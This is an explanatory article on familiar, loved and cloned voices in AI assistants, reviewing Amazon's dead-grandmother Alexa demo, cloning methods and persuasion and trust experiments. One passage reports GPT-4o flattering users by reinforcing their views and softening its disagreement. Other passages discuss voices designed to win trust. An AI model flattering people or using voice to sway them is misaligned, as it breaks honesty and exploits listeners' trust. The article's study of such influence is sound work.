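# Familiar and Loved Voices in AI Assistants: Influence, Consent and Manipulation

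## What is an emotionally loaded voice, and why might it move a listener?

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken questions and carry out spoken requests. For most of their history, they have used stock voices, which are ready-made voices that the listener does not associate with any particular person. Software can now also give an assistant a familiar voice, one that the listener can recognise as a particular person's, including the listener's own. If the listener is attached to that person, living or dead, it is a loved voice. Any of these voices is emotionally loaded if it is likely to stir feeling in the listener, whether because it sounds warm or because of whose voice it is. Some designers hope that this feeling will make people trust an assistant more. Critics worry that people may do what a loved voice asks, or stop questioning it, when they would have balked at the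 same words from a stranger.

Amazon gave the best-known demonstration in June 2022, at its re:MARS conference in Las Vegas. Rohit Prasad, the head scientist for Alexa, played a video in which a child asks whether Grandma can finish reading him *The Wizard of Oz*. Alexa answers "OK" in its usual voice, then continues the story in the voice of the boy's dead grandmother. OPB's *Amazon's Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative's voice* (2022) reports that Prasad told the audience AI could not take away the pain of loss but could make memories last. His team needed less than a minute of recorded speech, while the older method took hours in a studio.

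SiliconANGLE's *Amazon demos Alexa reading ‘The Wizard of Oz’* (2022) reports that Prasad presented this as a step towards a more empathetic assistant, given the "companionship relationship" that people have with Alexa. NBC News Clone's *Amazon’s Alexa may soon mimic voices, including of dead relatives*, a reformatted copy of an NBC News story, reports that he also named greater trust in Alexa as the aim. The copy is a poor source, though the aim fits the rest of what he said.

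Amazon seems never to have released the feature. There was no timeline for when or if customers would get it, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new pitch*. None of the voices Amazon offers in 2026 for Alexa+, the current version of the assistant, imitates a user's relative. Customers can choose from eight, and Amazon's help page *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* describes every Alexa+ voice as an enhanced version of the original Alexa. On 4 December 2026 the company added another voice in Germany and Austria, which it calls "feminine, powerful", according to mobiFlip's *Amazon spendiert Alexa+ eine neue Stimme* (2026).

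Amazon sold a Samuel L. Jackson voice for Alexa and later added the actor Melissa McCarthy and the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Jackson's was the top-selling digital purchase on Amazon's site on the day it launched, according to Amazon's *Alexa introduce me to Melissa and Shaq*. The company withdrew all three in 2023. The voices told jokes and read out the weather, but they did not work with shopping, lists or reminders, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The sales are good evidence that people will pay to hear a famous voice, but they don't show whether anyone would buy something because Jackson suggested it, since his voice could not be used for shopping.

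As of late 2026, people who want a familiar voice can turn to specialist companies. ElevenLabs sells voice clones, which are synthetic speech built from recordings of a particular person to sound like them. StoryFile, in Los Angeles, builds a digital double from a few photographs, a minute of audio and dozens of personal questions, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *死后用AI克隆体代替自己陪家人 外国记者实测后把全家吓毛了* (2026). *Clonage vocal* (Ernult, 2025) describes the French start-up HER, which combines voice AI with recorded memories. HereAfter AI lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in a person's recorded voice, according to *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026). Many of these companies sell to people who are mourning or expect to, and AI systems that imitate a dead person for those who knew them are called griefbots. A clone can speak any text it is given, whereas a recording can only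 repeat what the person once chose to say, though marketing sometimes conflates the two.

### Whose voice it is

Emotionally loaded voices differ in what the listener already associates with them. A listener has no prior associations with a warm stock voice, so any effect has to come from its sound and wording. Alexa+, for example, has a style called "Sweet", which Amazon describes as the user's biggest cheerleader. GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality* gives an example of how Alexa might answer in this style when asked how it is going, saying that it is "radiating pure joy!" Customers can pair the style with any of Alexa+'s eight voices. The two together make up a voice persona, which is the voice and manner of speaking that a designer or user gives an assistant. An experimenter who makes both the voice and the style warmer at once will not learn which of them moved the listener.

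The Alexa styles also show why influence by voice is a concern. Begeek's *Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026) points out that they change neither the accuracy of the answers nor the assistant's functions. If a customer trusts the sweet Alexa more than the brief one, the extra trust isn't based on better advice.

The user's own voice is a more unusual case, and so far its clearest use is outside assistants. Jules Rodriguez, an American with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away muscle control, had ElevenLabs clone his voice in June 2024 from earlier recordings. An older method of preserving it had sounded unnatural. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), which relays a Science News podcast, reports that when he heard the clone he felt he had come back to himself, and that his wife wept. The same clone can thus belong to two categories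 at once, in this case the user's own voice for him and a husband's voice for her, so any claim about its effect has to specify the listener.

The difference between a living relative's voice and a dead one's is partly practical. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave an AI clone her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. If the clone tells him something strange, he can call her and ask about it, which the boy in Amazon's video can't do because his relative is dead. A celebrity's voice differs from both because the listener may know it very well without the celebrity being aware of any relationship between them.

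### How software copies a voice

Voice cloning systems commonly work in three stages. An encoder reduces a recording to a list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds, regardless of the words. A synthesiser combines that list with new text to calculate the features of the new speech, such as how its pitch and the strength of each frequency change over time. A vocoder then turns those features into sound. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) treats the last two stages as one "decoder", and adds that it can start from another person's recording instead of text.

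In this last variant, which engineers call voice conversion, someone speaks and the software changes the voice but keeps the words. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the idea to some 65 years before generative AI. Prasad said his team needed only a small amount of audio because they treated the problem as voice conversion rather than speech generation, according to IoT World Today's *Amazon Alexa Replicates Dead Relative's Voice*. Text-to-speech systems can now also copy a new speaker's voice from seconds or minutes of audio, because engineers train them in advance on many other speakers. This is called "zero-shot cloning".

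Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how convincing voice clones are to 604 listeners. They used recordings of 220 American speakers and clones that they made with ElevenLabs. One group of 304 listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the voices to be the same person about 80% of the time.

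To check whether people simply tended to answer "same", the researchers also paired real speakers who sounded alike. They represented each speaker as 192 numbers, much as an encoder does, and found the closest match by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The matches averaged 0.6. The typical listener judged these similar-sounding pairs to be one person only 11% of the time, compared with 83% for a speaker and their clone and 100% for two real clips of one speaker. So the clones carried over something specific to the individual. They were still imperfect, since 59% of listeners answered "same" on every pair of real clips from one speaker, but only 27% did so when one of the clips was a clone.

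The other group, of 300, heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The study's clips averaged a little over five seconds, which makes the task harder than it would be in a conversation. But the listeners were concentrating only on spotting fakes, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse when distracted.

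In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also found that clones could sound as real as human recordings, though not more so. They cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of audio each, and removed breaths and other noises from both the clones and the human recordings, which took away some of the cues that listeners say they rely on. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not improve their judgements. Cloning has presumably improved since researchers made these recordings, so the detection rates are more likely to overstate than understate how well listeners can recognise cloned voices today.

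These numbers are limited evidence about loved voices for two reasons. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a wife of thirty years might detect a fake of her husband's voice much more reliably than a stranger would. More importantly, a voice can move a listener without fooling them. Detection matters a great deal when a fraudster phones in a daughter's voice, but the user of an assistant usually knows that it is a machine. The boy in Amazon's video asked Alexa for his grandmother's voice himself, so if it sways him, it will not be because he thinks she is speaking.

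### Why a known voice might matter

The most developed explanation is that people remember a familiar voice together with what they know of its owner, including the owner's character and their shared history, so hearing the voice brings some of that back. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, review research suggesting that this can happen even when the listener does not consciously identify the speaker. The memories can be detailed. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) includes testimony from someone who reports seeing "the chair, the blanket, the look on her face" while listening to an AI rendering of their mother's voice.

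Kuch and colleagues separate three possible results of such a memory that people often treat as one. The weakest is *identity activation*, in which the voice leads the listener to recognise its owner or recall what they know and feel about that person. This may affect how the listener perceives the new speaker, but only indirectly. A child who hears his grandmother's voice from a loudspeaker and thinks of her has undergone identity activation, even if his opinion of Alexa does not change.

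*Trait transfer* requires more, namely that the listener credits the assistant with some of the voice owner's qualities, so that judgements of the assistant move towards judgements of that person. If the grandmother was patient, Alexa now seems patient. Bad qualities can transfer too, so the voice of an uncle who is always wrong about money ought to make an assistant's financial advice less credible. The hypothesis that familiar voices increase trust is therefore different from trait transfer, which predicts more trust only when the listener trusts the voice's owner.

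The strongest effect is *person reconstruction*, in which the voice brings back the listener's whole impression of its owner, and the listener judges the artificial speaker much as they would judge that person across many traits. Public alarm about cloned voices tends to assume something close to this. Android Central's *Amazon wants Alexa to mimic your dead relatives* reported a warning from Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University in Australia, after the 2022 demonstration. He said that a user could forget they were talking to an Amazon product if it spoke in a loved one's voice. This was a conjecture, and Kuch and colleagues found little beyond activation in two experiments based on their distinction.

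A voice might also move listeners because it sounds like their own, which requires no memory of another person. People tend to like what resembles them, and Kuch and colleagues cite earlier work in which an artificial speaker became more likeable when its voice resembled the listener's, whether or not the listener noticed. If that is right, similarity, unlike recognition, could influence people without their knowledge, which would make it harder to guard against and harder to consent to.

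Attachment to a celebrity runs in one direction. Psychologists call this a parasocial relationship, in which a listener feels they know a performer who has never heard of them. Kuch and colleagues suggest that followers of an online creator may rely more on voice and appearance because that is mostly how they know the person, while people who have met someone face to face have much else to go on. They proposed this after the fact to explain uneven results. If they are right, a closer relationship does not always give a voice alone more influence, contrary to what many people would assume. A mother's voice may stir far more memory and feeling in her son than a podcaster's, yet do less by itself to decide how he responds, because he also knows how she argues, what she would never say and when she is joking.

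Attention is a more modest explanation. A known voice may be harder to ignore than an unknown one, so the listener takes in a message they would otherwise have missed. This would matter most where people don't register what an assistant tells them, but it gives no reason to think they will agree with the message once they hear it.

In principle, these explanations make different predictions. If the effect comes from stored knowledge of a person, it should depend on whose voice it is. If it comes from similarity, it should occur even when listeners don't recognise the voice. If it comes from attention, people should notice and remember more without changing their opinions. An experiment that compares one familiar voice with one unfamiliar voice cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the two voices also differ in warmth or clarity, it may not even show that familiarity was the cause.

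### Why familiarity can backfire

People who know a voice well remember in detail how the person speaks, so they can notice small differences in a clone's rhythm, timing and accent that a stranger would miss. Kuch and colleagues argue that these differences may shift the listener's attention from the person to whether the voice is authentic. The listener then doesn't feel the warmth the voice was meant to bring. This problem doesn't arise with a stock voice, because listeners have no original to compare it with.

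A reporter who tried StoryFile's service had roughly this experience, according to 凤凰网. He put his digital double into the family group chat, and his relatives found its movements stiff and its tone wooden, with none of his warmth. It also got details of his life wrong. He had mentioned that he whistled to call his cat, and the double turned this into a part-time career as a cat whistler. It made up memories too, and he eventually deleted it. This was one family who knew they were looking at a double, and it had a moving face as well as a voice, so the story cannot show how much of the discomfort the voice caused. But it does suggest that relatives check both what a double says and how it sounds against the person they know, which a stranger cannot do.

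Rodriguez's wife knew her husband's voice at least as well as the reporter's family knew his, and she wept when she heard the clone. The quality of the copies may explain some of the difference in their reactions. I suspect it also mattered who was speaking. Her husband was alive and choosing the words, so the clone gave him back his voice, while the reporter's double used his voice to say things he had never thought of.

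Kuch and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which familiar voices kept some persuasive force in emotionally charged situations despite technical flaws. Those listeners had only the voice to judge. In Kuch's own experiments, a visible animated character spoke, and people remarked on the mismatch between the voice and the figure. A smart speaker has no face to clash with the voice, so listeners may respond to it more as they would to a telephone call than to an animated character.

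### What counts as an effect

Researchers measure different things when they test whether a voice "works", and a result for one does not carry over to another. The easiest measure to collect is a rating. Lavan and colleagues had people listen to single sentences from a standard reading passage about rainbows and rate how trustworthy and how dominant each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. Listeners rated the artificial voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of them as more trustworthy too, although the researchers had expected artificial voices to sound less trustworthy. These ratings capture first impressions, but the sentences contained no request, so the ratings don't show whether someone who finds a voice trustworthy would agree to a request for money.

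A stated intention is a step closer to behaviour. The researcher describes or plays a request and asks whether the listener would go along with it. The answer has no consequences for the listener, and people may misjudge what they would do when tired, frightened or in a hurry, which is when a loved voice might matter most. Better evidence comes from observing whether the listener actually follows the advice, hands over the information or takes the tablet. In research on voices, "compliance" can mean either doing what the voice asks or saying that one would, so it is always worth checking which one a study measured.

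Resistance needs to be measured separately from compliance because the two can change independently. It includes refusing a request, arguing against it or scrutinising it, and in care it also includes fighting off help. A patient may grumble and demand reasons but still take the medicine, while another may forget the medicine without having resisted at all. An experiment that counted only agreements could therefore miss some of a voice's effects. If the request is harmless and nearly everyone agrees to it, the voice could make people less inclined to ask who wants this and why without changing the rate of compliance.

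## Does a warm or emotional stock voice persuade?

The largest experiments on this question suggest that the tone of a stock voice affects how well it persuades, but they don't suggest that warmth is what makes it persuasive. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) reports five randomised field experiments covering 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. Each customer heard a randomly assigned voice, so differences in results between voices should come from the voices and not from differences in who answered.

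The researchers varied four features of the calls: emotional tone (gentle, stern or coquettish), how old the voice sounded, whether it sounded male or female, and the illocutionary act, meaning what a sentence does, such as stating or asking.

The gentle and stern tones both beat the coquettish one. Plain statements beat questions and rhetorical phrasings, though this finding concerns wording more than sound. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. These effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the level of the city and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend. Jia and colleagues conclude that no voice is best everywhere and that companies should match the voice to the situation.

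The gentle and stern voices both did better than the coquettish one, though they are near opposites in warmth. If warmth were what persuaded customers, the stern voice should have done poorly. A simpler explanation is that flirtatiousness is out of place in a call from a company, and customers reacted badly to it. In that case, the experiments show that the wrong tone can make a call less effective, but not whether a kind tone works better than a businesslike one.

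The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the paper's abstract ranks the voices without giving the gaps between them or naming the outcome that counted as persuasion. With this many calls, even a tiny gap would be statistically significant. If the five experiments were equal in size, each compared two voices, and 5% of customers said yes, then each voice would have made about 12,400 calls, and a difference of roughly half a percentage point would be significant. That would matter to a company that makes millions of calls, but it would hardly show that a voice can override anyone's judgement.

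### Cheerful, flat and gloomy voices

An earlier and much smaller experiment did compare a cheerful voice with a flat one. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people online to imagine they were shopping with a voice assistant. Each person heard one synthetic voice read short reviews of six household products, such as dishwasher soap. After each review, they said how likely they were to buy the product. At the end, they rated how compelling and how convincing the voice was.

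For favourable reviews, listeners found the cheerful voice about as persuasive as the flat one. For unfavourable reviews, a sad or frustrated voice was clearly less persuasive than a flat one, so the flat voice was better at putting people off a bad product. Pias and colleagues also report that positive tones were much more persuasive than negative ones, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the cheerful voices read only favourable reviews and the sad or frustrated voices read only unfavourable ones.

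The apparent age and gender of the voice mattered in combination. Listeners rated a middle-aged man's voice 0.67 points more persuasive than a middle-aged woman's, and a younger woman's voice 0.63 points more persuasive than a middle-aged woman's. Both gaps were about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Listeners said the middle-aged male voices sounded experienced and the younger female voices soothing. But both gaps are measured against the middle-aged woman's voice, so listeners may have marked her down rather than favored the other two. Neither this experiment nor the sales calls showed a simple advantage for male or female voices.

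Nobody in the study bought anything, and the link from voice to purchase is weaker than it first appears. Pias and colleagues used a statistical model in which the voice affects how persuasive it seems, which then affects the decision to buy. But people answered the purchase questions before they rated the voice, so someone who had already leaned towards the advice six times might conclude that the voice must have been convincing. The model can't rule this out, and Pias and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the combination of age and gender on purchase decisions.

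### Why a preferred voice may not persuade

The same listeners disagreed about what they liked. One found the assistant's friendly voice inviting and comfortable, while another suspected that an enthusiastic voice was "selling something". Several preferred a flat voice because it seemed unbiased. Warmth can make a speaker pleasant but also make listeners think about what the speaker wants, and the second effect may cancel out the first. When the researchers invited people to invent their own assistant's voice, some chose Morgan Freeman or Ellen DeGeneres. These choices show which voices people would enjoy, but don't establish whether they would follow recommendations given in those voices.

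Pias and colleagues interpret their results using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. According to this model, superficial cues such as tone have the most influence when people are unable or unwilling to think hard about a message, and the quality of the argument matters more when they do. If this is right, a pleasant voice should help sell soap more than it helps sell a mortgage, at least to someone who reads the mortgage terms. It should also have more influence on people who are tired or distracted, as they often are when they talk to a device in the kitchen.

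Liking a voice does seem to go with trusting the assistant. In a second analysis of the same 335 people, *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) found that listeners trusted an assistant more when they found its voice attractive. Listeners again found cheerful voices no more attractive than flat ones. The trust and attractiveness ratings came from the same questionnaire, and a person who is generally pleased with an assistant may rate it highly on everything.

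*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that people misjudge what persuades them. The researchers recruited 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model since retired, for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The AI was told to defend one side or the other, or was given no position. A control group only recorded their own views. Everyone marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation or recording.

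Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI defended that view, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it defended the opposite view. Yet they rated the two sets of conversations as about equally persuasive. The same speech software voiced both sides, so the difference probably came from the arguments. The AI gave new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and in 88% when it argued "too far". It engaged with the reasons people gave for disagreeing 83% of the time when it argued "not far enough", but only about 25% of the time when it argued "too far". Listeners' own attitudes may also explain part of the gap, since there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far.

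Flattery had a similar split effect. A second AI model read the transcripts and marked those in which GPT-4o had reinforced the user's view or softened its disagreement until little of it remained. People in those conversations felt better, thought the AI agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and how far people's opinions moved. However, between 87% and 98% of the conversations in each group contained flattery, which left few without it for comparison and weakens the result. The study also looked at flattering words, and a warm tone of voice might work differently. Still, it gives a good reason not to treat people's ratings of persuasiveness as a measure of how far their opinions changed.

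### Does speaking add anything to the words?

Frantzi and colleagues found that a talking AI can change opinions, but they had no group that typed, so their experiment doesn't show whether talking helped. They call the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents sparse. Pias and colleagues cite earlier work in which spoken recommendations were more effective than written ones, but that work predates assistants that can hold an open-ended conversation.

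In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI persuaders changed people's views more than control conversations did, in both text and audio. The results don't establish whether audio was more or less persuasive than text, because only 24 people took part in the audio version and 32 in the standard text version. Groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for persuasion research. The audio participants also saw a written transcript as they talked, so they could reread arguments, which someone talking to a smart speaker can't do.

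Speech adds tone, but it also takes away the chance to skim, go back and check one sentence against another. A listener might agree more readily because a weak step in the argument went by before they could examine it, or they might miss the strongest point and remain unmoved. An experiment that only counted changes of opinion couldn't separate these two effects from the effect of tone. Researchers would need to compare at least a flat voice, a warm voice and a text version of the same words.

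### From a phone call to a daily assistant

Even a precise estimate from sales calls might not apply to an assistant at home. The person who answers a sales call did not ask for it, usually hears the voice once and can hang up. They also know, or soon guess, that the caller wants their money. Someone who uses an assistant every day starts most of the conversations, may have picked the voice and learns whether the advice is any good. After a year of correct train times and good recipes, that experience may influence them more than the tone of any one answer. Long use could also make them less likely to check the answers, and trust that came from habit could then be mistaken for an effect of the voice.

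How much people must give up to comply with a request matters too. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls asking borrowers who had fallen behind on their loans to pay. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Bringing in human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but not all of it. A year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom humans had called throughout, and they were more likely to miss later payments. Human and AI callers differ in much more than sound, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of voice. But it suggests that success in getting people to agree to small requests is a poor guide to what happens when agreeing requires a real sacrifice.

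The best experiment on use over weeks is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, though it measured well-being and not persuasion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended, giving nine groups of about 109 people. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, meaning use that has started to cause trouble in someone's life.

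The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that people were less lonely on average after the study, especially if they had used the engaging voice. It also warned that long daily use could do harm, for example by reducing time with real people, and the press repeated this warning widely. OpenAI's summary of that analysis associated voice with better well-being when used briefly and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. The revised analysis found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, so the trial no longer supports the claim that an engaging voice makes people less lonely or more dependent than text does.

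People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whether they typed or talked. Lonelier people may have turned to it more often, so the pattern does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. An engaging voice might have a different effect on someone who talks to it for two hours every evening, or after a year instead of a month.

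Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it as company tended to be more dependent on it. This finding is the most relevant to persuasion because a dependent user may find it harder to refuse a suggestion, but the trial did not test that. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) tracked how about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode changed their use over three months, but it did not test whether they took the assistant's advice either.

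Researchers could test this more directly by giving people assistants that differ only in tone, letting them get used to the voice for several weeks, and then having every assistant make the same suggestions, some good and some plainly bad but harmless. If the warm voice worked by helping people pay attention, its users should follow more of the good suggestions and turn down the bad ones. If it made them less critical, they would follow more of both.

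## Do people trust an assistant that sounds like themselves?

The best evidence that people trust an assistant that sounds like them comes from a game played for small sums of money. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), Schanke, Burtch and Ray asked people whether they would risk trusting a partner that was really a computer program. Some of these partners spoke in a clone of the person's own voice. Players could lose money by trusting the wrong partner, so the game measured behaviour and not just ratings.

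### A promise in your own voice

The participant, player A, could stay out of the game or opt in. Eyal Zamir's 2024 review of a later version of the study, on the legal site Jotwell, gives the payoffs. Staying out left A with $1.25. If A opted in, player B could either keep the money, which gave B $3.50 and A nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $2.50 whatever the die showed, and gave A $3.50 unless it showed a one, in which case A got nothing.

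On these figures, a roll is worth about $2.92 to A on average, so if A cared only about money, they should opt in if they thought B was at least 43% likely to roll. But B earns a dollar more by not rolling, so A needs a reason to believe B will give up that dollar.

B could give a reason in a message sent before A decided. The researchers took the messages from earlier versions of the game in which people had played both parts, and most were promises to roll. The program always rolled, so nobody who trusted it was cheated, but participants could not have known this when they chose.

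The 1,118 participants, all from the United States or Canada, phoned a free number and read a consent statement aloud. A server recorded them and randomly assigned each to one of seven conditions. If the condition called for a voice clone, software used the recording to create the partner's message in the participant's own voice by the time they started the game on a website. Other participants got the message in writing, in a default computer voice or not at all. The researchers also told some participants that their partner was an AI.

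The paper reports the differences between messages as regression coefficients. Readers can combine these with the overall opt-in rate of 75.4% to work out how many people opted in after each kind of message.

| Message from the partner | Group not told it was an AI | Group told it was an AI | Opted in (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 236 | 387 of 567 (68%) |
| Written | 109 | no such group | 90 of 109 (83%) |
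| Default computer voice | 108 | 107 | 170 of 215 (79%) |
| Clone of the participant's voice | 112 | 115 | 196 of 227 (86%) |

The coefficient for the default voice, compared with the clone, was −0.515. Raising *e* to that power turns it into an odds ratio of about 0.60. With the clone, 196 people opted in and 31 stayed out, which is odds of 6.3 to 1. With the default voice the odds were 3.8 to 1, or about 60% as high. This does not mean that 40% fewer people trusted the default voice. The actual gap was about seven percentage points. (The paper also prints an intercept of 0.108, which would put the clone's opt-in rate at only 53% and must be a mistake.)

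Schanke and colleagues emphasise a larger number, the 89.5% opt-in rate among people who heard a clone and knew that their partner was an AI. That is 14 points above the overall rate, but half of all participants received no message, which lowers the overall rate. This group also had the highest rate of the seven groups, and the highest result in any such comparison is usually partly due to luck. Among people who heard a clone but were not told that their partner was an AI, about 83% opted in.

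### How well the result holds up

The clone did not do significantly better than a written message, but with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good. A promise in plain text took people most of the way from 68% to 86%. The default voice gained 11 points over silence, and the clone added less than that over the default voice. The partner's promise seems to have mattered more than the voice it came in.

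The researchers compared many pairs of groups, which raises the chance that some differences will look significant by accident. Before correction for this, the disclosed clone's advantage over the default voice was significant at the usual 5% level. After correction, it was significant only at the 10% level, though the clone's advantage over no message remained significant.

The default voice was a problem too, because it was always the same man's. Slightly under half of the participants were women, so for them the clone differed from the default voice in sex as well as in being their own. If the man's voice was unpleasant, any other voice might have done better.

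A follow-on experiment with 666 people dealt with part of this. It compared the clone and the male voice with a voice picked at random from a public collection of recordings. All the participants knew their partner was an AI. The researchers measured how much each voice differed from the participant's own in pitch, noisiness, and the tiny irregularities of pitch and loudness known as jitter and shimmer. The closer the match, the more likely the participant was to opt in.

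Schanke and colleagues take this to mean that clones work by making people feel that the partner is like them. That may be right, but they measured how the voices sounded, not what participants felt. They also randomised which voice people heard but not how closely it matched their own, so closely matched voices may have differed from the others in some other way that affected the results.

Schanke, Burtch and Ray's *Digital Lyrebirds* (2024), the full version of the research, is more convincing because it compares clones with random voices instead of one man's. People again trusted the partner significantly more when it used their own voice, and the effect was stronger when the audio was clearer. The researchers made the clones in the 2022 paper from telephone recordings, using an open-source copy of a 2018 system, and thought the results rather rough. A company using current software could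 presumably make better clones and so win more trust.

These experiments tested a single decision about a stranger, with very little at stake. Opting in was also a good bet because the program always rolled. The experiments show that people are somewhat more willing to believe a promise made in their own voice, but not that they would go along with a bad promise once they had reason to doubt it.

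### Did it help to know that the partner was an AI?

In the 2022 experiment, about 75% of people opted in, whether or not they knew that their partner was an AI. *Digital Lyrebirds* found no evidence that this disclosure weakened the clone's effect.

That is surprising given a field experiment that Schanke and colleagues discuss, in which a Chinese lender used an AI to phone customers about renewing their loans. Disclosing that the caller was an AI cut renewals by up to 79.7%. Culture may explain some of the difference, and so may the stakes, since one study involved loans and the other a dollar or two. Schanke and colleagues also suggest that the voices in their own study sounded so artificial that people had already guessed they were AI. If so, people learned nothing new from the disclosure, and the study is a poor guide to what would happen with a clone that could pass for human.

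Zamir points out a more basic limit. The researchers disclosed that the partner was a bot, but not that it was imitating the participant. A reminder that an assistant is a machine gives users no reason to discount its voice, but they learn something about the company if they find out that it copied their own voice to win them over. Zamir thinks that disclosing the imitation might have changed people's decisions, and that they have a right to know about it even if it wouldn't.

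### Voices that are only similar

A voice can resemble the listener's without being a copy of it. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, has studied this resemblance through timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness. Her findings appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2026, and the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* summarises them.

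Hyun's team first analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to a panel of investors. (The number is so large that it probably counts each pairing of an entrepreneur with an investor.) Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose vocal timbre was closer to their own. The team then analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They had no recordings of the people who gave money, so they measured how close each campaigner's voice was to an average voice, reasoning that this would sound familiar to the most people. Campaigners with more average voices raised more money.

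Both findings are correlations. According to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), an interview with Hyun, the link with timbre remained after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch. But people who sound alike may also come from the same region or be of similar age, and an investor might back someone for those reasons rather than because of their voice.

The Kickstarter result is also weakened by uncertainty about whether people prefer average voices. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) found that German listeners rated voices like their own as more likeable and trustworthy, but average voices had no such advantage. However, *Social voice judgement is dyadic* (2026) found that people rated more typical voices more highly. If Jaggy and colleagues are right, Hyun's average-sounding campaigners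 may have succeeded for some other reason, such as better microphones or an accent that viewers associate with competence.

Hyun's experiments are better evidence for cause and effect. In four of them, people listened to advertisements and had more trust in speakers whose timbre resembled their own. *A Threat or a Promise?* (Hyun, 2023), her doctoral dissertation, presents an earlier version of the research, with five laboratory studies using both human and AI voices. People trusted the similar voice more, and in turn were more likely to accept its recommendation.

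The size of these effects is harder to determine. According to the university's summary, average voices raised a Kickstarter campaign's "success rate by hundreds of dollars per contributor", but a success rate can't be measured in dollars. The summary also goes beyond the findings by applying them to the voices of people we know and trust. Hyun measured similarity in timbre, and a trusted person's voice may sound nothing like the listener's, even if they are mother and son.

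Hyun told Nautilus that a similar voice counts most when people have no other means of judging what they hear. A Kickstarter finding in the dissertation also suggests this, since the advantage of an average voice shrank when the site's staff had endorsed the campaign. Hyun's description fits the trust game, where players had only one message to go on, better than it fits a household assistant that someone has used for months.

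Software and human listeners also judge the similarity of voices somewhat differently. In the first of five experiments, Jaggy and colleagues had 94 people judge how similar pairs of men's voices sounded, and compared their answers with a speaker-recognition system's. The typical correlation was moderate, at 0.37. A company that used software to match a voice to a customer's would sometimes choose one that the customer thought sounded nothing like their own.

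### An assistant with a similar personality

An assistant can also resemble its user in manner. Listeners tend to hear a fast, loud voice as extroverted and a slow, quiet one as introverted, so a designer can make the same script sound outgoing or reserved. Neuroscience News' *Siri and Alexa Reimagined* reports that a team led from Penn State University tried this with 401 people and got a result that seems to contradict the others.

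The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group chose an assistant from five voices. The researchers told the second group they would match them with an assistant suited to their personality, but actually assigned one at random. A control group got an extroverted or introverted assistant at random and was told nothing about matching. Everyone then listened to the assistant give misinformation in answer to questions about COVID-19.

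People who felt that the assistant's personality was like theirs found it more attractive and trustworthy, whether or not the likeness was real. But among unvaccinated people whose assigned assistant actually shared their personality, as many as 38% moved *towards* vaccination after hearing the misinformation. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listen more carefully to an assistant that resembles them, making them more likely to notice that it is trying to persuade them.

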